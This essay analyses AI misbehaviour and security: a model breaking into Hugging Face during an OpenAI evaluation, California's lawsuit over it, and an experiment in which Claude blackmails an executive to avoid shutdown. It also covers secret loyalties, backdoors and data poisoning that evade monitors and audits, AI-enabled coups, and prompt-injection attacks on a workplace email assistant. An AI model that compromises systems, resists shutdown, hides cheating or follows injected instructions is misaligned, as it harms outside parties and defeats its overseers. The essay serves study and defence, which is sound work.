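OpenAI has encouraging preliminary evidence about ordinary use. In a test it built after the incident, running ExploitGym with the instructions and software that surround its public models could reduce attempts to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. If the rate fell from 20% of runs to 0.2%, a million runs would still include 2,000 attempts. The tendency to make these attempts would also return whenever someone used the model without that software, as OpenAI did in July.

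Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*, argues that better infrastructure won't be enough as models become more capable, and that developers have to fix their training but don't know how. The lack of a training fix is a good reason to build better infrastructure anyway. But a company that relied on infrastructure alone might stop seeing intrusions in tests and wrongly conclude that the model had become better behaved.

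### What California would have to prove

The state is suing under California's laws on public nuisance and unfair competition. Neither requires a court to decide whether a model wanted anything.

A public nuisance is roughly something that harms health or interferes with people's use of their property, and affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at once. The interference must be substantial and unreasonable, and the defendant must have caused or helped create it. The usual remedy is an order to remove the nuisance, so the state has to be concerned with more than one past attack.

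The number of people affected may be the hardest part of the nuisance claim. Hugging Face is one company, and it could bring its own claim. Bonta's broader theory is that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone with a computer on the internet. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) objects to making the public pay to protect itself from "unsafe experiments". A risk can sometimes be a nuisance before the feared harm occurs, as courts have found with explosives stored near houses. But the neighbours of an explosives store are easy to identify, while OpenAI's tests expose a vast number of people to a risk that is hard to measure. OpenAI can also argue that its tests help defenders and that it has now made the tests safer.

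California's unfair competition law covers more than competition between companies. It prohibits any business practice that is unlawful, unfair or fraudulent. An "unlawful" practice breaks some other law. Courts disagree about how to define an "unfair" one, but a common approach weighs the harm against the company's reasons for the practice. For a "fraudulent" practice, the state has to show that the public was likely to be deceived, but not that OpenAI intended to deceive anyone.

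The deception claim may be easier to prove because it depends on comparing OpenAI's statements with its conduct. Bonta alleges that the company assured the public it ran these tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI has since acknowledged that its reasoning monitors didn't cover the tests in question. This acknowledgment helps the state only if OpenAI's earlier statements implied that the monitors covered those tests, and a general statement that a company monitors its models is not a promise to monitor every test.

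The models' tendencies still matter as evidence of what OpenAI knew. Under an old common-law rule, someone who knowingly keeps a dangerous dog is liable if it bites a visitor, whether or not the dog is to blame. California isn't suing under that rule, but its case has a similar structure. Bonta rejects the word "rogue" yet alleges that OpenAI knew its models could be deceptive and adversarial in pursuit of their tasks. Without that knowledge, the attack would look much more like bad luck. So the state needs some of the alignment researchers' evidence, even though it dislikes the "rogue AI" story that often comes with it.

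OpenAI's response has a similar difficulty. If every major lab has identified the problem, OpenAI will struggle to show that it was a surprise, though it may be able to show that it was no more careless than its competitors.

Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The diagnosis would affect what the order should require. Stronger isolation would protect outsiders during tests, but if the model tends to cheat, OpenAI would also need to change its training and limit where it uses the model. A court can check fairly easily whether a test is cut off from the internet and monitored, but it would have much more trouble checking whether training had removed the tendency to cheat. An order would therefore probably focus on isolation, monitoring and disclosure, even if the judge fully accepted OpenAI's account of the misalignment.

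## Secret loyalties planted in a model during training

Someone with access to a model's training could deliberately make it serve their interests, whereas OpenAI did not mean to train models that would attack another company. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a model as having a secret loyalty if someone has intentionally caused it to advance a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors, users or other people it affects. The actor could be a government, a company or an executive. Researchers call this actor the model's principal, but "beneficiary" is clearer because "principal" normally means someone the model is meant to obey.

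Unlike the earlier cases, this one is still a proposed threat. Researchers have built small models with secret loyalties in order to study them, but there is no publicly known case of someone planting one in a commercial model.

A threat model can adequately describe someone who plants a secret loyalty, since that person has a motive and access to the training process. But the attacker can leave once training is over, and the model then acts on his behalf using the ordinary permissions its users gave it. A security engineer looking for an intruder would not find one. An alignment researcher might notice that the model was pursuing the wrong goals, but could easily mistake this for an accident of training and ask the person responsible to help retrain it.

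By Christiano's definition, the model is aligned with whoever it secretly serves and misaligned with everyone else who thinks they control it. Planting a secret loyalty depends on alignment research, because an attacker also needs a way to make a model reliably pursue a chosen goal.

### Integrity

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) treats secret loyalties as a security problem. Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of information. A hospital loses confidentiality if a stranger reads a patient's blood type, availability if the surgeon can't open the record, and integrity if somebody changes the blood type from A to B. The loss of integrity may be the most dangerous because the record looks normal.

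Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications" that could compromise a system's behaviour. Either kind is enough to violate it, so a chief executive who has the authority to change how a model is trained still violates its integrity if he does so secretly.

Sabotage makes a model worse at its job, whereas subversion makes it serve the attacker. The crudest subversion is a general political bias, which testers can find by asking many political questions. A backdoor is harder to find because the bad behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a particular phrase. For example, a coding model with a backdoor might write secure software for everyone except government contractors.

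A model with a sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger, because it would decide for itself when and how to help its beneficiary. Banerjee and Aarne thought that models were not yet capable of this but might be soon. The agents that later attacked Hugging Face, aiming to pass off their cheating as honest work, had some of the necessary skills.

The damage would continue after the attack was discovered. Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese intelligence officers poisoning a popular coding model in 2028. When its developer finds out nine months later, nobody can tell which of the software written in the meantime is safe.

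### Who could reach the training

| Adversary | Main ways in | Banerjee and Aarne's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign states | Hacking, recruiting staff, compromising suppliers | Most likely to attack |
| Insiders | Their own access to data and training systems | Moderately likely |
| Misaligned AI systems | Access they receive for coding and research | Probably not capable yet, but may be soon |
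| Terrorist groups | Poisoning public data | Moderately likely to try, less likely to succeed |

They leave out ordinary criminals, who can make more money from ransomware with less effort.

The third row most directly combines the report's two descriptions of harm. AI companies use their models to help build new ones, so a misaligned model could tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals. The model would be an insider threat, and engineers would have to limit its access much as they would an employee's.

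An attacker's options depend on the stage of development. In pre-training, a model learns from a huge amount of text, much of it from the public web. An outsider can plant documents there, but can't be sure that they will get past the developer's filters or that their effect will survive later training. This sometimes works. In 2025, a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text in public code repositories, DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then get around the model's safeguards.

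Post-training, which teaches a model how to behave, uses smaller and mostly private datasets. An attacker usually needs inside access to change them, but has much more control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies also check this data less carefully. After training, an attacker could replace the model with a poisoned copy.

### Fingerprints and tests of behaviour

A developer can detect that a model has been replaced with an altered copy, without knowing how the copy behaves, by checking a signed fingerprint of the model's weights. Changing even one of the billions of weights would change the fingerprint. Apple's phones check the same kind of fingerprint before they send a request to a server.

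Testers who look for a backdoor by trying different inputs have a much harder task. Suppose a random string of eight letters triggers it. There are 26^8, or about 209 billion, possible strings, so a million different guesses would have about a one in 200,000 chance of including the right one. A real trigger may be easier to guess, and researchers can also search a model's internal workings for signs of one. But passing a test shows only how a model behaves in situations like those tested.

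A matching fingerprint, however, proves only that the model is the one somebody approved. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Banerjee and Aarne cite the fraud as a warning about powerful executives, but it also closely resembled a backdoor. A signature check would have confirmed that the cars were running genuine Volkswagen software, and the cars passed their laboratory tests. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring emissions on the road.

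Fingerprints are also less useful during training, because the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with. The developer could save a copy at each step, but a trillion-parameter model takes up two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, so saving 100,000 steps would take 200 petabytes. Banerjee and Aarne would like research on making training runs exactly repeatable, so that an auditor could rerun part of one from the recorded data, code and random numbers and check whether the result matched.

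Signed records of the data itself are more practical. They can show where each item came from, who changed it and which model wrote it, if a model did. Investigators can search these records when a model misbehaves, though the records don't establish that the data is harmless. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises the possibility that defenders can win only if developers record all their training data. If so, companies would have to start before the threat becomes serious, because they can't reconstruct a missing record afterwards.

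Banerjee and Aarne want developers to combine four defences: securing the systems used for training, auditing the data, auditing the finished model, and controlling the model once it is in use. The last, known as AI control, assumes that the other three may have failed. The operator monitors the model, limits what it can do, and isolates it where possible. This is sensible, but the monitor is often a model too, and an attacker inside the company might well compromise both. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a finding that 32 poisoned examples were enough to put a backdoor in a safety filter.

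### What the experiments found

In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in language models and found that the backdoors survived safety training. Training the models against their bad behaviour could teach them to hide it better. A developer therefore can't assume that ordinary safety training will remove what an attacker has planted. The experiment didn't show that such behaviour arises naturally, because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves. Later work found that a fairly simple check of the models' internal activity could detect the backdoors, although nobody knows whether it would catch a model trained to evade it.

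In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models of up to 32 billion parameters that were loyal to a particular politician. The models encouraged users who expressed extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and otherwise behaved normally.

The loyalty appeared in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, in at most 2.5% of similar conversations that didn't, and in at most 1% where the politician was someone else. Auditors then questioned the models in five ways, without looking inside them. None of these methods exposed the loyalty when the auditors didn't know who the beneficiary was, even if they knew what activated it. When they knew the beneficiary's name, the best detection rate for any method on any model was 17%.

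Each of those rates comes from only 30 answers, so a zero is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Besides missing a planted loyalty, auditors could also report one that wasn't there. When they knew both the politician and the condition, they saw the behaviour in 40% to 50% of conversations with the main trained models, but they saw something similar in 70% of conversations with the smallest model before its loyalty training.

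Checking the training data worked better. A language model prompted to rate how worrying each sample was gave poisoned examples high ratings, though its precision fell as their share of the data shrank. The smallest share tested was about 3%, far more than an attacker may need. Anthropic, the UK's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of up to 13 billion parameters, regardless of how much other data the models were trained on.

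Banerjee and Aarne use this figure to show how good a filter would have to be. If a filter removes a share *t* of poisoned documents, an attacker who needs 250 to get through must plant

250 / (1 − t)

At 99.9%, that is 250,000 documents, which they estimate would be only about 0.0003% of the training text for a very large model. The estimate assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model hundreds of times larger than any in the experiment, which nobody has shown. False alarms do less harm here than in the search for violent users, because a developer loses very little by wrongly discarding one document in a thousand, while wrongly flagging a person could lead to a police visit.

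### Harmless data that isn't

Filtering depends on someone recognising bad data by looking at it. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) showed that the effect of poisoned data can depend on the clean data around it. The researchers told a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user named Michael. A second copy of the model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

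Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on regression, the statistical method of dividing an effect among possible causes. In the poisoned lists, the number task and Michael's name always appear together, so the model can't tell which of them goes with German. Let *a* be the weight it gives to the task and *b* the weight it gives to the name. Suppose, arbitrarily, that the task is three times as prominent. To fit the poisoned data, the model needs

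3a + b = 1

Many pairs of weights satisfy this. Training tends to produce small ones, and the pair with the smallest sum of squares is a = 0.3 and b = 0.1. The name therefore has little effect in a conversation that isn't about numbers. The clean lists contain the task without the hidden German influence, so they add the requirement 3a = 0. This makes a = 0 and b = 1, so the name produces the whole effect.

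The same thing happened with misalignment, a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues trained a model on examples of cheating, under an instruction that asked for it. When they used only these examples, roughly 7% of the model's answers under that instruction were misaligned, about the same as before training. When they added clean examples, the rate rose to 16% under that instruction but stayed the same under a normal one. An auditor could therefore make a serious mistake by training a test model on the suspicious data alone, seeing nothing wrong, and approving the data.

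Anthropic has also shown that poisoned data can get past a realistic monitor. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) told a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned without alerting a monitor similar to one the company uses. After enough attempts, Claude succeeded. The researchers deliberately gave it an advantage by letting it practise against the monitor, and Anthropic also has other defences.

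An outsider wouldn't normally get that practice, but an insider might. This is why Banerjee and Aarne want developers to keep their filters secret. By Kerckhoffs's rule, developers should also plan for details of the filters to leak.

### Do the results apply to larger models?

The German experiment used a model with eight billion parameters, which is far smaller than the leading companies' models. Clarke and colleagues found much the same effect in a second small model, although with enough poisoned data that model learned German even without the clean lists. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of what would happen in a commercial model, which learns from far more varied data and goes through more training afterwards.

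Evidence that a defence can fail is more likely to apply to larger models than the exact failure rate is. According to Voss (2026), in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time*, Anthropic reproduced its result on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, so that problem, at least, isn't limited to small models. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 models in which larger models learned malicious behaviour from a small amount of poisoned data faster than smaller ones.

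Some of the evidence about larger models is reassuring. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on five models, three of which the company had trained to sabotage it. A person working with an automated auditor identified all three and cleared the other two. Random guessing would get all five right about 3% of the time, so this was probably skill. But a competent attacker would also train the model to hide its sabotage, which Anthropic had not done.

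### AI-enabled coups

The worst outcome that researchers describe is a coup. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that AI could let a very small group seize power over a country. They reasoned that a plotter depends on soldiers and officials who might refuse, and would need far fewer of them if AI systems did the work. This resembles the earlier point about the 1,000 surveillance analysts.

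Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identified three main dangers. A leader could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems openly loyal to him. Someone could plant secret loyalties in systems that other people trusted. Or a few people could get exclusive access to AI much better than everyone else's at planning, persuasion or cyberattacks.

Secret loyalties would be most useful to a plotter without an army. If he controlled the training of models that the armed forces bought, the armed forces would themselves deploy models loyal to him. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* describes a slower route, in which secretly loyal models take over AI research and make sure that their successors share the loyalty.

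One objection is that too much has to go right for such a plot to work. The plotter must plant a loyalty that survives later training, keep his colleagues from noticing, get the model into the right institutions, and trust it to act correctly in a situation he can't rehearse. Other companies' models might also expose the loyalty, which is why Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several developers and have the models check each other's work. Many people who want power also have simpler ways to get it. For example, a head of government who can order officials to use AI as he likes may not need a secret loyalty.

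These are good reasons to think such a coup is unlikely in any given year, but weaker reasons to ignore it, because the harm could be enormous and hard to reverse. Most of the defences also help against ordinary spies. The objection would be much weaker if one company got far ahead of the rest, since there would be no comparable model to check its work.

People also disagree about whether auditors would notice a secret loyalty. Forethought believed that behavioural tests could probably catch one in current models, though this might change as models get better at keeping secrets. Lamerton and Roger studied a loyalty that was active only in rare circumstances, which may explain why their results seem to contradict Forethought's view. A loyalty that affects more conversations is more useful to whoever planted it, but also easier to find. Suppose auditors read 5,000 conversations and would recognise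 the loyalty in any conversation it affected. They would have a 99% chance of seeing it if it affected one conversation in 1,000, but only about a 0.05% chance if it affected one in ten million.

The most worrying case for auditors is a model that behaves perfectly for years and acts on its secret loyalty only when its beneficiary has a real chance of taking power. Its earlier conversations would contain no evidence of the loyalty.

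Auditors looking for secret loyalties have one advantage over people looking for accidental misalignment, which could take almost any form. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* points out that a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary. Few people could both plant one and profit from it, so auditors could list the likely candidates and check whether a model treats any of them unusually well. Lamerton and Roger's 17% result suggests that this will help only modestly until the tests improve.

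### Auditing the developer

The people who might plant a secret loyalty include those who run AI companies. Banerjee and Aarne warn that senior executives can often override security controls, give a business reason for unusual access and influence internal reviews. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that developers restrict and check everyone's access to training, including executives'. Requiring two people to approve each change would help, but the safeguard would be much weaker if one approver could fire the other.

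Outside auditors currently depend heavily on the company's cooperation. When Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report for METR, Anthropic had the right to veto publication and to remove any passage. It removed nothing, and METR says its conclusions didn't change during Anthropic's review. There is no reason to think Anthropic was hiding anything, but if the company's leaders were the adversary, a veto would let them suppress the audit exactly when the public needed it. METR expects different terms for future work.

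Banerjee's *Secretly Loyal AIs* counts a loyalty as secret even if evaluators have the skill to find it and lack only enough access to the model.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to do more of the checking. They propose that intelligence agencies try to break into AI companies' training systems, with the companies' agreement at first, and that private specialists try to poison models on separate test equipment. They also propose voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing information about attacks, and new research programmes. The standards would start with protection against adversaries who have up to $1 million and end with protection against states that can spend close to $1 billion and assign 1,000 people to one operation.

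This would help considerably against foreign spies. It would work poorly against a dishonest chief executive, who needs neither a large budget nor a large staff and can decline to follow a voluntary standard. The government is also an awkward choice as the only auditor, because it may want models to serve purposes that their developers and the public dispute, as it did in its argument with Anthropic. It would be safer to have several auditors who answer to different people and use their own tools.

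### Hidden and declared loyalties

Every commercial model is already loyal to somebody. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, puts the company's rules above those of its customers and users. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be enough to deal with loyalties that a company declares openly. People need to know about a loyalty before they can object to it or switch models because of it, so hidden loyalties need technical methods of detection.

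Real models don't always fit either category. In July 2025, users found that xAI's Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. xAI said this was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. Owain Evans, who studies how models generalise from their training, described a subtler case in an interview summarised by Qureshi. When the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, Claude gave a lower probability that the AI investment bubble would burst, but it didn't when the user mentioned Google or OpenAI.

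Neither would count as a secret loyalty under the research agenda's definition unless someone had caused it on purpose. Intent matters when deciding whether to look for a culprit or a fault in training, but it matters much less to an investor who took Claude's estimate as impartial. Outsiders usually can't tell whether the favouritism was deliberate. Auditors would do better to test for undisclosed favouritism first and then investigate whether anyone intended it.

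A loyalty can be dangerous even when it is declared openly. If a president announced that the army's AI systems would obey him personally, even against the courts, everyone would know whom the systems served, but the announcement would protect the public only if somebody could still stop him from deploying them.

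## Applying both methods to one workplace assistant

Many organisations give their staff AI assistants with access to company email. This example uses a fictional company with 400 employees. Each employee has an assistant that reads their email, remembers past work and can send messages. The employer is the operator, and the developer is an AI provider that runs the model on its own servers.

### Following the data

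A security engineer would start by drawing a diagram of where the data goes:

1. An email arrives from inside or outside the company.
2. The assistant's software combines it with the employee's request and notes from memory, and sends everything to the provider.
3. The model replies with text, or with a request to use a tool, such as the one that sends messages.
4. The software carries out the request, saves new notes to memory and adds an entry to a log that the employer can read.

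Engineers look most closely at the points where data passes from one party's control to another's. With this assistant, strangers' text comes in, whole emails go to the provider, and messages go out under an employee's name. Many people who write to the company won't know that a model reads their emails.

The engineer can then go through the diagram with a checklist. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg devised STRIDE, a checklist of security threats, at Microsoft in 1999. Researchers at KU Leuven later devised LINDDUN for privacy threats. Each name is made up of the initials of the threats on its list.

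| Checklist | Threat | Example |
|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | Spoofing | An outsider writes as the finance director |
| | Tampering | A colleague puts a false deadline in a document that the assistant reads |
| | Repudiation | An employee blames the assistant for an insult she wrote, and nobody can prove otherwise |
| | Information disclosure | The assistant sends a client's contract to a stranger |
| | Denial of service | Thousands of long emails use up the assistant's daily allowance |
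| | Elevation of privilege | An email makes the assistant do something only its user may order |
| LINDDUN | Linking | The employer connects an employee's scattered mentions of back pain |
| | Identifying | The employer works out who wrote an anonymous survey answer |
| | Non-repudiation | The log proves that an employee drafted a complaint she never sent |
| | Detecting | The assistant refuses to discuss a file, which reveals that the file exists |
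| | Data disclosure | The provider receives a whole mailbox when it needs one email |
| | Unawareness | Clients don't know that a model reads what they write |
| | Non-compliance | The employer keeps notes for longer than the law allows |

An outside sender can write anything, as often as he likes, and can buy the same assistant to practise on. A colleague can do more because her emails look trustworthy and she can edit shared documents. STRIDE suits both cases because each person would be doing something without permission.

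LINDDUN is more useful for analyzing the employer and the provider, because both already have access. The employer can read the logs and memory and rewrite the assistant's instructions. A search meant only to find out why a project is late could also show who has been talking to a union. The provider receives the text of every email the assistant reads, and a court could order it to keep that text, as happened to OpenAI. Sealed servers like Apple's would reduce this risk, but Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, notes that using them can't prove that a model's answers are correct.

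### Text that acts as an instruction

The easiest way for an outsider to gain privileges may be prompt injection, in which text that the model reads acts as an instruction. The model receives the employee's request and the email as a single stream of text. Markers separate the two, but nothing beyond the model's training enforces that separation. Rescorla mentions a researcher who found hidden instructions in 18 academic papers in 2025, such as an order to give only positive reviews. A supplier could similarly hide a line in an invoice telling the assistant to forward the company's latest bank statement.

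Researchers often tested defences against fixed lists of attacks, which made the defences look better than they were. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) adapted attacks to 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, and these succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. One defence, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text to keep the model focused on it. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95%. One successful attack presented the malicious steps as something the model had to do before it could complete the user's task, so repeating the task didn't help.

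Some newer models resist prompt injection much better. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. That result is still compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. If the 2.0% figure applied to the fictional company, someone who sent 15 emails to each of its 400 employees would take over about eight assistants on average. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted attacks in the chat itself better than attacks that arrived through tools and outside content, as an email would.

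Google DeepMind's *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., November 2026) describes a harder test. Sixteen AI agents worked in teams, shared notes and made up to 320 attempts in each of 100 scenarios to get a model to take one action unrelated to its task. In one scenario, they tried to make a model that was booking a tutoring session also record someone's blood pressure. Gemini 4 Argon was the attacking model in all the results below.

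| Model under attack | Scenarios in which it resisted 150 attempts | Scenarios in which it resisted every attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted 150 attempts in at least 96% of scenarios when weaker models attacked it. A defence that works this year may therefore fail next year if the attacking models are stronger.

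The results probably overstate the danger to a real company. Google had switched off the defences outside the model. The researchers also chose harmless goals, to test whether a model follows instructions from the right people rather than whether it detects a crime. A model might be less likely to comply with a request for bank statements. The attacking agents also saw a score after each attempt showing how close they had come. A stranger who emails a company gets no score, though he can practise on his own copy of the assistant.

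Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely only on hardening the model. Rescorla recommends treating the model as "maximally malicious" and limiting what it can do. For example, the employer could stop the assistant from writing to a new address when it has just read an outsider's email. That would protect the bank statement, but a supplier's hidden text could still lead the assistant to recommend that supplier's bid, because the assistant needs no special permission to make a recommendation.

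### What the assistant is trying to do

An alignment researcher would ask whose instructions prevail. Under a ranking like OpenAI's, the provider's rules come first, then the employer's, then the employee's, and text in an email has no authority. But much office work arrives as emailed requests. If the finance director asks for the March figures, the employee probably wants her assistant to send them. The assistant can treat the email as evidence of what the employee wants rather than as an order. It then has to judge which requests she would agree to, and attackers will try to make their requests sound like ones she would approve.

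The ranking can also work against the employee. Suppose she asks for help with a complaint about her manager, and the employer has told the assistant to report anything that might embarrass the company. An assistant aligned with the employer would help her write the complaint and then report her. The provider could forbid secret reporting.

Instructions are often unclear. An employee who tells her assistant to sort out a customer's complaint by Friday might want it to apologise, pay a refund or just find out what happened. A cautious assistant would draft a reply and check with her. One whose training rewarded finished tasks might promise a refund that the company won't pay. Rescorla mentions a Meta safety and alignment employee whose agent tried to delete all her messages, with no attacker involved. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes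 a calendar assistant that moves a meeting because its user has an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease. The user agrees to the move, but the assistant also reveals the appointment to the user's colleagues.

The assistant might also pursue a clear goal by means that nobody wants. Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* describes an experiment in which Claude had access to a fictional company's email. Claude learned that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut Claude down at 5 p.m. It threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. The researchers designed the situation, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often assistants blackmail people.

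A milder version seems more likely. An assistant trying to get an overdue report from a colleague might mention a disciplinary warning that it remembers from an old email.

### The harms together

| Harm | Person harmed | Found through | Control | Who must apply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice makes the assistant forward a contract | Client | STRIDE | Block messages to new addresses after the assistant reads outside text | Employer |
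| A colleague plants a false deadline | Employee who relies on it | STRIDE | Record where each remembered fact came from | Provider |
| The employer searches memories for union supporters | Employees | LINDDUN | Let only the employee open her assistant's memory | Provider, backed by law or a staff agreement |
| A court obtains stored emails | Employees and people who write to them | LINDDUN | Don't store the text | Provider |
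| The assistant reveals a medical appointment | Employee | LINDDUN and alignment | Leave out private details unless she approves | Employer sets the rule, provider trains the model |
| It secretly reports a complaint | Employee | LINDDUN and alignment | Forbid secret reporting | Provider |
| It promises a refund that the company won't pay | Customer | Alignment | Ask before making a commitment | Employer and provider |
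| It uses a disciplinary warning to put pressure on someone | Colleague | Alignment | Train the model not to coerce people, and keep personnel matters out of its memory | Provider and employer |

An engineer who treated the model as malicious could prevent the last harm by stopping the assistant from writing to colleagues, but that would make the assistant nearly useless. Alignment work is most valuable for harms like this, where the assistant does something it is allowed to do but does it badly.

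The employer is the adversary when it searches the assistant's memories or has it report complaints, so the employer can't be the only one responsible for preventing these uses. The provider can build in limits, but the employer is its customer and may choose a more accommodating provider, as the Pentagon did.

### Two conflicts between controls

STRIDE lists repudiation as a threat because people can deny what they did, while LINDDUN lists non-repudiation because they can't. To find out how text in an invoice took control of the assistant, the security team needs a record of everything the assistant read and did. That record also gives the employer a detailed history of each employee's day, including messages the employee decided not to send.

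As a compromise, the employer could delete the log after 30 days, but if an attack came to light after two months, the evidence would be gone. The employer could instead encrypt the log so that the security team and a staff representative must open it together, though this would slow the response to an attack under way.

The other conflict is over how often the assistant should ask for approval. Doshi and colleagues suggest sorting an agent's actions into those the software always blocks, always requires, always allows, or refers to the user. They would refer only uncertain or high-stakes cases, because people who get too many requests stop reading them. But goals in an office are often unclear, and an alignment researcher would want the assistant to ask whenever one is.

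As an invented example, suppose an employee who gets two requests a day from the assistant rejects 90% of the malicious ones, while one who gets 50 a day rejects only 20%. Asking 50 times a day instead of twice would prevent misunderstandings, but it would also make an attack that needs the employee's approval eight times as likely to succeed (80% instead of 10%). Designers could reduce the problem by making questions about what the employee meant look different from requests for permission.

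### A harm that only the staff could describe

Suppose the company has a warehouse where workers email their supervisor to swap shifts. They often give a vague reason, such as a family matter, and she doesn't ask for details. One man is caring for a father with dementia and doesn't want people at work to know. When the supervisor prepares for his annual review, her assistant accurately tells her that he has cited a family matter nine times since June.

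Nobody attacked the system, the supervisor had already received all nine emails, and the assistant did what she wanted. But the staff had relied on her forgetting the emails. Now they have to explain themselves or stop asking for swaps.

An engineer could classify this afterwards as linking, and it clearly breaches contextual integrity. But an analyst who didn't know about the custom would have had no reason to look for the harm. Once somebody knows about the custom, the harm is easy to prevent, because the assistant can just not keep notes about shift swaps. The staff may not want to describe the custom to their employer, so a union or an outside researcher may have to ask them.

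### Proposals to join the fields

Qi and colleagues want risk managers to set explicit safety and security goals side by side, without treating them as the same. Lin and colleagues also call for a unified framework. If one goal is left implicit, people may forget it. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration had to issue guidance telling medical device makers to consider cybersecurity, although it already had rules for managing safety risks. Qi and colleagues also searched a 2023 technical report on one of Meta's language models and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times.

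They warn that the goals can clash, because training a model to withstand attacks can make it less accurate in ordinary use. At the fictional company, an assistant trained to be very suspicious of email might ignore the finance director's emails. Their proposal is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decisions, such as how much to log, to the analyst.

Richard Ngo went further in *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, a talk based on research he did at OpenAI. He suggested dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He argued that people will misuse AI agents by giving them a goal and leaving them to work, and that the process will then look much as it would if the agents had chosen the goal themselves. The technical work also overlaps, since detecting a model that is waiting to turn against its developer is much like detecting a backdoor. Ngo would instead look for a "misaligned coalition",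 a group of humans and AIs trying to gain power illegitimately, whether humans or AIs are in charge.

This works well for containment, since a block on new addresses protects the client whether a stranger, an employee or the model caused the message. It works less well for repairs. If an employee told the assistant to threaten a colleague, the employer should deal with the employee. If the assistant did so without being told to, the provider has to fix the model, and its other customers have the same problem. Most workplace harms have nothing to do with seizing power. An employer that lawfully reads its own logs can harm its staff without being a misaligned coalition.

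### Analysing hazards without an adversary

Nancy Leveson's Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which safety engineers use in industries such as aviation, doesn't require an adversary. They treat accidents as failures to keep a system under control, which can happen even when every part works. *RL-STPA* (2026) sets out five steps, which an analyst could apply to the assistant like this:

1. Define the losses to prevent, such as colleagues learning about an employee's illness.
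2. Draw who controls what, and what feedback they get. The employee instructs the assistant, the assistant controls the outgoing messages, and the employee may see them only after they have gone.
3. List unsafe actions. The assistant might send a message it shouldn't, fail to send one it should, or send it before the employee has corrected it.
4. Work out why each could happen, for example because of prompt injection, an unclear request or an out-of-date note.
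5. Turn the results into requirements, such as keeping private details out of messages unless the employee approves.

This method is attractive because it lists attacks and misunderstandings together at step 4, and one requirement may deal with both. Doshi and colleagues used an adapted version to write rules for their calendar assistant. They then had a program search a simplified model of the system for leaks, checking every sequence of actions up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks in the model without the rules. It found none once the rules were added, and the assistant could still move meetings and notify people. In practice, the guarantee would depend on accurate labels, because software can't block a private detail that someone has labelled as public.

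*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied STPA and two related methods to coding agents inside a generic AI company reconstructed from public documents. The documents identified someone who could expand a model's use but nobody who could reduce it. The fictional employer may well have the same gap if each department head can request the assistant and nobody is responsible for withdrawing it.

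STPA depends heavily on the list of losses. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts might find different hazards, and that defining losses from the developer's point of view seems to understate the stakes. If an employer left its own surveillance of staff off the list, analysts would be unlikely to identify it in the later steps. Doshi and colleagues start more broadly, with the values of everyone affected by the system, including people who only attend the meetings. But in their example, they inferred those values themselves.

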